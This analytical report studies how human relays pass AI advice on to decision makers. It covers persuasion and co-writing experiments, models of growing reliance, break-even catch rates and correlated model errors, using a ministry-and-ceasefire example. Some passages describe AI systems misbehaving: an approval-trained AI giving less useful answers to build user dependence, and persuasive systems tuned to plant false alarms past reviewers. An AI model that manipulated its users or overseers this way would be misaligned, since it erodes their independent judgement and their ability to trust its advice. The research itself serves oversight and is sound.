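The models also had instructions to persuade, which an analyst's tool normally would not. However, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found that five models used persuasive techniques in virtually all everyday conversations without being told to. Those five models relied heavily on appeals to logic and on numbers, which analysts learn to respect. The audit counted techniques and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

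The effect of a single conversation fades. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, and in 2026 an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement grew over two weeks, but the study had only 53 participants. Fading does little to protect a minister whose analyst talks to the AI in the morning and submits a report that afternoon. An analyst who uses the AI every day may also never have a break long enough for the effect to fade.

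### Writing with a slanted assistant

Analysts will write with AI systems as well as ask them questions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the now very old model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side of the argument without telling the participants.

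Participants who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in their posts. Some accepted suggestions to save time, but this does not explain the whole effect. Participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post leaned towards the assistant's view. Their opinions also shifted, and in a later survey 45% of those who had used an assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

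Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. An analyst who already expects the ceasefire to collapse is probably less likely than others to notice that an assistant's suggestions lean the same way.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than pre-written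 arguments did.

An analyst could therefore delete every sentence the AI proposed and still submit a report that reflects the AI's view. Separating the AI's contributions from the analyst's, as Pfaff recommends, would not reveal this influence, but a log of the suggestions the analyst saw might.

#### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned participants about the AI's bias, either before or after they wrote, but the participants' opinions still shifted. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to sell shoppers sponsored products. When the researchers labelled those products and told shoppers in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning.

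These results are a reason to doubt that knowing about the risk, which the EU's AI Act expects of overseers among other things, is enough to protect relays. However, the warnings were general and did not identify which suggestion was slanted or what it left out. A more specific warning would give an analyst something to check.

### Persuasion at second hand

There appears to be no published experiment in which a person persuaded by an AI goes on to persuade someone else. Jakesch and colleagues came close, because their participants wrote the kind of posts that other people would normally read. The 500 judges read the posts and classified the opinions in them, but the researchers did not measure whether the posts changed the judges' own opinions.

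Two other experiments are indirectly relevant. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that people who had talked to a consistently agreeable chatbot picked up its habit of expressing agreement and used it in later conversations. An opposing chatbot did not make people express more disagreement. This is evidence that people can pass on a chatbot's manner of speaking, which is different from passing on its conclusions. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people found an AI persuader more persuasive when another AI agent in the conversation acted convinced than when it acted unconvinced. However, neither condition differed significantly from the control, and the agent that acted convinced was an AI, not a human relay.

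In the triclosan experiment, which involved no AI, people who thought the chemical was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring points. An analyst convinced that the ceasefire will collapse might likewise drop caveats without meaning to mislead anyone.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning relays to talk with an AI that argues for one side or the other, then having each relay brief someone who has not used the AI. The difference in views between the two groups of listeners would show how much of the AI's influence passed through the relays. A third group could read the AI's text directly, to show whether the relays weakened or strengthened that influence.

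### Checking less once there is an answer

A relay can also let wrong advice through by checking it less, without finding the AI's arguments especially convincing. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, could look anything up, and earned more for accurate answers. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

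Saving time in this way is sensible when the AI's confidence is justified. The researchers had adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 90% of the statements rated at 90% were true. Putting in less effort also did little harm to the quality of participants' own information. Their larger mistake was to trust themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and when the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer.

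The finding counts against the idea that people accept whatever a machine tells them. It also seems to conflict with the writing experiments, in which people moved towards the AI's position without noticing. Both results could hold if people resist an answer that openly contradicts their own but are less able to resist suggestions that arrive while they are still making up their minds. In that case, a relay who sees only a score may be less likely to be persuaded than one who drafts with the system all day.

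Less checking is more dangerous when an AI's confidence is unreliable. A fluent draft can state its correct and incorrect claims with equal confidence, and the relay will probably check the most confident errors least. The call screeners who resisted many wrong scores had their own evidence from the callers, which an analyst working only from the AI's summary lacks.

### A model of growing reliance

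Most of these experiments cover a single session, while an analyst may use the same system for years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a simple equation for how reliance could grow over that time:

e′ = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here *e* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice, and *e′* is that share one round later. The number *h* is how strongly each round of use builds reliance, and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. The first term is the reliance that remains after fading. The second is new reliance, which can come only from behaviour that did not already follow the advice, so growth slows as *e* rises.

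Suppose an analyst starts at 0.2, with *h* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.02. After one round, reliance is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 0.24. It then continues to rise:

| Rounds of use | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Reliance stops growing when the gain in each round equals the loss, which happens at *h* ÷ (*h* + *d*), or about 0.71. This final level does not depend on the starting point, so with these values a sceptical analyst and a trusting one would eventually rely on the AI equally. If the minister follows the analyst's advice in four cases out of five, the share of the minister's decisions that follow the AI rises from 16% to 57%. This happens without any change in the minister, who may not know that the analyst now relies more on the AI.

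These values are illustrative, not measured from real analysts, and Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature". It has no term for trust lost when the AI makes an obvious mistake. It also assumes that in each round a person either follows the AI's advice or does what they would have done anyway, whereas analysts often use advice to reach some other conclusion. In the model, reliance grows the same way whether the advice is sound or wrong, although growing reliance on a good adviser may be an improvement.

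### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A simple remedy is for relays to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. An analyst cannot read several thousand reports first, but can record a rough estimate based on what they already know. With that record, one sentence can show the minister how far the AI moved the analyst's estimate: "The analyst put the chance at 30% before reading the AI's draft and 45% afterwards."

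*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well judging first works, from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people had their own answer and the AI disagreed, they rejected the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of those where it was right.

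Berger and colleagues prefer an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This second person went against the AI in 47% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and 29% of those where it was right. Across all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

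The result depends on how often the AI is right. In every 1,000 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person about 340 times, and it was right in about 210 of these disputes and wrong in about 130. People who saw its advice reached the correct answer in about 175 of the disputes, and the tiebreakers in about 210. If the AI were right in fewer than about half of the disputes, and the other rates stayed the same, people who judged first and stuck to their answers would do better. That could happen if the AI were trying to mislead or handled the subject badly.

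Judging first may also lose its effect over time. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed. Over 300 rounds, their judgements became more biased even though they always answered first. An analyst's own estimates may likewise become less independent with every AI draft they read. An organisation could check for this by occasionally giving analysts cases the AI has not seen and comparing their estimates with those of colleagues who rarely use it.

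### Rotating relays

If reliance grows with use, an organisation could replace its relays before their reliance grows too far. With the values above, a ministry that brought in a new analyst every ten rounds, each starting at 0.2, would have an average reliance of about 0.34 instead of 0.71. If the new analysts already used AI heavily and started at 0.5, the average would be about 0.56.

Oberman's analysis gives another reason to keep such relationships short. An AI trained to win its user's approval may gain from giving slightly less useful answers that build dependence, because a dependent user approves more readily later. The AI gains from this only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the system's best strategy includes building dependence if its influence resets after 16 rounds, but not if it resets after 15. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions.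 Rotating staff would remove the incentive to build dependence only if the system could not carry its influence over to the next analyst.

Rotation does not undo decisions that the AI has already influenced, and a new analyst who prepares by reading the previous analyst's reports may absorb the AI's view from them. Each departing analyst also takes away knowledge of the subject. Moving analysts between AI-assisted and unaided work on the same region would preserve that knowledge and give them practice at judging the evidence for themselves.

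### Separating the questioner from the briefer

A ministry could also have one person question the AI and another brief the minister. The briefer would read a written account and so avoid the extra persuasive effect of conversation, though no experiment seems to have tested this with AI advice. If the briefer reads only the questioner's report, caveats can be lost in the extra hand-off, and the briefer may be as convinced by a trusted colleague as the minister would have been.

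The separation is more promising if the briefer also sees some of the original evidence and forms a view before reading the report. The briefer would then resemble the tiebreaker in Berger and colleagues' arrangement, whose judgement was useful because it was independent of the AI's. When the briefer and the AI disagreed, the minister could hear both estimates and the reason for the difference. This takes more staff time, but the ministry would not need it for every judgement. In the ten datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, and only those cases needed a second person.

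The questioner would still be exposed to the AI. Limiting the system to short, slow replies might help, since these limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments. But they also cut the number of claims by two-thirds, and an analyst needs some of that information. A ministry could instead let the system produce long answers but have the questioner record an estimate first, then read them with the sources open.

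## How much wrong advice a relay must stop to offset the authority it adds

A relay who stops some wrong advice can still do harm overall if decision makers follow the rest more readily because a person delivered it. A short calculation gives the share of wrong advice the relay must stop to do more good than harm.

Let *p* be the share of wrong advice that a decision maker follows when it comes directly from the AI, *q* the share they follow when it comes through a relay, and *c* the relay's catch rate. The relay lets through a share 1 − *c* of the wrong advice, and the decision maker follows a share *q* of that. The relay therefore reduces harmful influence only if

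(1 − c)q < p, which means c > 1 − p/q

The break-even catch rate is 1 − *p*/*q*. It is zero if the relay adds no authority, and 50% if decision makers follow the relay twice as often as they follow the AI.

In the savings-bank experiment, customers followed advice from the AI in 68.3% of cases and identical advice from a banker working with the AI in 79.2%. To break even, the banker would have to stop about 14% of wrong advice (1 − 0.683/0.792). Yang and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the effect is 15.5 points, which raises *q*, the rate for the banker, to 83.8% and the break-even catch rate to about 18%.

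| Relay's catch rate | Wrong advice followed, out of 100 pieces, if q is 79.2% | The same if q is 83.8% |
|---|---|---|
| No relay | 68 | 68 |
| 5% | 75 | 80 |
| 14% | 68 | 72 |
| 30% | 55 | 59 |
| 45% | 44 | 46 |

Given the uncertainty in the adjusted effect, the break-even rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 26%. Using the rates from the online version of the experiment, 65% and 71%, it is about 8%. The bankers caught roughly 45% of the AI's errors, more than any of these break-even rates require. The Allegheny call screeners would also exceed them all, but a relay who signs drafts without reading them would not reach even the lowest.

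### Why the threshold could be much higher

The advice was right on all four loans behind the 68.3% and 79.2%, so the experiment did not measure how often customers follow wrong advice from either source. If both rates were lower for wrong advice by the same proportion, the threshold would not change. But if the banker's involvement adds a fixed number of percentage points to the rate, the threshold rises as *p* falls. For example, if customers followed only 40% of the AI's wrong advice and 55.5% of the banker's, the banker would need to catch 28% of the wrong advice.

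The gap may also be wider for leaders. A minister who distrusts AI systems and has relied on the same briefer for years might follow 30% of wrong advice when it comes from the AI and 80% when it comes from the briefer. At these invented rates, the briefer would have to catch 63% of the wrong advice to offset the added authority. In tasks where a human name makes people less likely to follow advice, a relay reduces harmful influence even without catching any errors.

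The formula also assumes that the decision maker never makes the wrong choice once the relay has stopped the wrong advice. In fact they may reach the same wrong conclusion unaided. If they would do so in a share *b* of cases, the condition becomes

c > (q − p) ÷ (q − b)

With the savings-bank rates and *b* at 50%, the relay has to catch 37% of the wrong advice. If *b* is 65.5%, the share of advice that customers in the banker's group agreed with before they received it, the relay has to catch 80%. The threshold rises because blocking advice achieves little when the decision maker was already leaning the same way.

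A relay does much better by replacing wrong advice with right advice than by just dropping it. If the decision maker follows the correction 79.2% of the time, they still choose wrongly in 20.8% of the cases the relay catches, and the relay must catch about 19% of wrong advice to offset the authority it adds. So an analyst who finds that the ceasefire estimate rests on one side's reports should tell the minister so instead of quietly dropping the estimate, particularly if the minister already expects a collapse.

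### Sound advice that the relay blocks

The same arithmetic applies to sound advice. If the relay wrongly blocks a share *w* of it, the decision maker follows a share (1 − *w*)*q*, compared with *p* when the advice comes directly. At the savings-bank rates, a relay can therefore block up to 14% of sound advice and the decision maker will still follow at least as much of it as without the relay. This figure is better supported than the one for wrong advice, because customers in the experiment were responding to sound advice.

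Customers would follow 68 of 100 sound pieces of advice if they came directly from the AI, 71 if they came through a relay who blocks 10% of them, and 60 if the relay blocks 24%, which is the earlier rough estimate for the bankers. If 30 of every 100 pieces of advice are wrong, a relay with the bankers' rates would keep customers from following about seven of the wrong ones, but also about six of the sound ones.

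The same relay becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong only five times in 100, the relay stops customers from following about one wrong piece of advice and nearly eight sound ones. That could still be worthwhile for arrests or military strikes, where one wrong action may do far more damage than several missed opportunities, but it would not be for the loans. An organisation that upgrades its AI system therefore needs to measure the effect of its relays again, because they may now do more harm than good.

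### Adding the effect of lost caveats

If a relay drops caveats that would have made the decision maker hesitate, *q* rises further. No one appears to have measured by how much, so the increases in this table are invented.

| Invented rise in q from lost caveats | Resulting q | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 14% |
| 5 points | 84.2% | 19% |
| 10 points | 89.2% | 23% |
| 15 points | 94.2% | 27% |

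A relay who catches 20% of errors would reduce harm in the first two rows and increase it in the others. The relay probably adds more authority to wrong advice than to sound advice, because warnings about lopsided sources are more likely to accompany judgements that turn out wrong, and a brief that drops those warnings makes both kinds of judgement look equally solid.

### Counting one AI twice

A minister often hears from several relays and may treat their agreement as evidence. Suppose a minister thinks a collapse is as likely as not, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that one is coming. The odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second, independent source that is equally reliable agrees, the odds quadruple again to 16:1, or about 94%.

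If both relays repeat one AI system's answer, the second report adds nothing and the probability that the answer is right stays at 80%. A minister who mistakes the two for independent reports will think the chance of error is 6% when it is 20%. A third relay with the same answer would raise the minister's confidence to 98%, but the true probability would still be 80%. The president's daily briefs produced this kind of false corroboration by repeating a few sources.

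Real relays are often partly independent. If the second relay copies the AI's answer half the time and otherwise forms a view from separate evidence of the same quality, agreement raises the probability that the answer is right to 86%. To make that adjustment, the minister has to know how often the second relay copies, and this is rarely written down.

People are bad at distinguishing shared sources from independent ones, even when the sources are in plain view. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that participants were just as confident in a conclusion when several reports drew it from one source as when they drew it from several independent sources. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count correlated information twice, though the extent varies considerably from person to person, and that complexity makes the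 problem worse. The mistake may be preventable, as UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai has found a way to keep people from making it.

#### Using a different AI for the second opinion

Giving each analyst a system from a different company helps less than it might seem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and warns that counting providers can overstate the diversity of a group of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These models are old, but newer ones still share much of their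 training data.

Those correlations overstate the problem somewhat. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same surprising outcomes affect every forecaster's errors. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never met. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

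The minister's arithmetic changes whatever the cause. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models are each right on every easy question and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Even if they share no training data, their agreement on a yes-or-no question justifies 89% confidence, rather than the 94% that independent errors would justify, because both make all their errors on the hard questions.

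A minister could also try to check the analyst by asking a chatbot the same question. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models this case and notes that an adviser can often predict the chatbot's answer by asking it first. An adviser who knows that the minister will check can shift their recommendation to offset the answer. The adviser does worst when the chance of a check is neither very low nor very high, because the same recommendation then has to work whether or not the minister checks. If the analyst got the view from that chatbot, the check gives the minister no independent evidence.

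### What a relay without evidence can add

Information theory sets a limit on relays that does not depend on any experiment. If the briefing depends on the truth only through the AI's draft, then

I(truth; briefing) ≤ I(truth; draft)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result, called the data processing inequality, means that nobody can add information about the ceasefire by rewording a draft about it. If the draft's yes-or-no judgement is right 80% of the time, a briefer who accidentally reverses one judgement in ten lowers its accuracy to 74%, and even skilful rewording cannot raise it above 80%.

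The inequality explains why a model at the end of the library chain could not restore the lost details. It does not apply to a relay who has other evidence, such as a nurse who has examined the patient, and even general knowledge of the subject counts as evidence. But a briefer who received the draft ten minutes before the meeting may have very little to add.

The limit also applies to information, not decision quality, so a relay with no evidence of its own can still help a decision maker who would misuse the original advice, as the loan specialists misused the full probability.

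### Relays with aims of their own

Relays may also have reasons to slant a message. Economists study this with models of cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the listener cannot verify them. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends these models to a chain of intermediaries who each want to influence the final decision. As long as nobody randomises their messages, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and a chain never transmits more information than direct communication would.

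*Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives an example of how one relay can ruin a chain. In ceasefire terms, suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the minister wants a response that matches it. An expert who can see the danger wants a response 0.1 higher. The minister knows this, so can't trust a precise report but can trust a rough one of "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The minister responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges.

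If the chain also includes a relay who wants a response 0.8 above the danger, that relay will always report "high", because on hearing "low" they prefer a response of 0.65 to one of 0.15. The minister then learns nothing, wherever in the chain the relay sits. Bias does no damage here until it passes a threshold, beyond which no information gets through. A relay with a bias below 0.25 would pass on both messages faithfully, because on hearing "low" they would still prefer 0.15 to 0.65.

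Two relays with that extreme bias can pass on the truth where one cannot, if the expert tells both and each reports separately. If their reports differ, the minister assumes there is no danger and does nothing, which both relays want to avoid. Neither can gain by exaggerating alone, so both tell the truth. This supports briefing a minister through separate channels, but the threat of inaction works only if the relays cannot agree on a story. Two analysts convinced by the same AI will give matching reports without any agreement, so the minister will see no mismatch to punish.

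#### Relays who add noise on purpose

The results change when the mediator randomises. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) analyses a mediator who has no information of their own but can commit to a partly random rule for turning an expert's reports into messages. The mediator sometimes passes on a message that the expert dislikes, which can make honest reporting worthwhile for an expert who would otherwise exaggerate.

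The gain from mediation depends on how biased the expert is. The formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), which restate a 2009 result by Goltsman and colleagues, imply that the best neutral mediator reduces the minister's average squared error by less than 3% when the expert's bias is 0.1 and by 25% when it is 0.25, a level at which direct talk conveys nothing. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) also cites some experimental support, a finding by Blume, Lai and Lim that mediation made senders reveal more, to the receiver's benefit.

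A ministry is unlikely to tell its briefers to garble messages at random, and a minister who caught a briefer doing so would probably stop listening. Human relays do add noise by accident, but it doesn't follow a known rule, so it gives the AI advisor no incentive to be more honest.

Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information* models a setting closer to an ordinary office, where several employees each have some of the information. Under simple conditions, the best arrangement has one intermediary who gathers their information and reports to the manager. That intermediary is valuable because they combine evidence, which someone who only forwards one AI draft does not do.

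### Systems that plan around the relay

A persuasive AI system could also adapt to the relay. The theory of Bayesian persuasion covers a sender who chooses in advance how to reveal information, when everyone knows what the sender chose. Suppose the chance of collapse in any month is 30%, and the minister evacuates only if the chance seems to be at least 50%. A developer who wants evacuations could build a system that raises the alarm before every real collapse and also in three out of seven months without one. The chance of collapse after an alarm is then exactly 50%, so the minister evacuates in 60% of months.

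Now suppose a more cautious analyst, who would evacuate only at 60%, stands between the system and the minister and can suppress alarms. The developer then has to cut false alarms until an alarm means a 60% chance, and the minister evacuates 50% of the time. The analyst has no evidence and catches no particular error, but the system's alarms become more reliable because they have to get past the analyst. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* finds that a sender who faces a hierarchy can simply aim at its least persuadable member.

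*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) proves that if mediators can only obscure what they receive, one mediator never helps the sender. Adding a second can leave the sender better off than with just one, because the first may stop obscuring the message to keep the second from obscuring it even more. An extra layer of review therefore does not always add protection, although the sender can never do better through mediators than by reaching the decision maker directly.

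This result differs from the break-even calculation, in which a relay who catches too little increases the AI's influence, because the two make different assumptions about what the decision maker knows. The minister in the theory knows how the system and every relay behave and gives each message the weight it deserves, so a human messenger adds no undeserved authority. The savings bank's customers gave the banker extra weight although the bankers had not made the advice more accurate. Real ministers may not know that an AI was involved, let alone how often it raises false alarms. The theorem is therefore reassuring mainly for organisations that measure and disclose how their relays perform.

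### Checking that nobody can see

All of these models leave out the relay's effort, and the break-even calculation treats the catch rate as fixed. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) studies an intermediary whose investigation is costly and hidden from the principal who relies on it. The principal can base rewards only on what happens afterwards, and the paper shows that such rewards cannot always produce the investigation the principal wants.

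Results are an especially weak guide to how well an analyst checks the AI's advice when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an analyst who signs every draft unread will be right 90% of the time. One who corrects 40% of the errors and adds none will be right 94% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably from their records would take several hundred judgements, and many intelligence judgements never turn out clearly right or wrong. If the ministry planted 20 errors in each analyst's drafts, the first would catch none and the second about eight.
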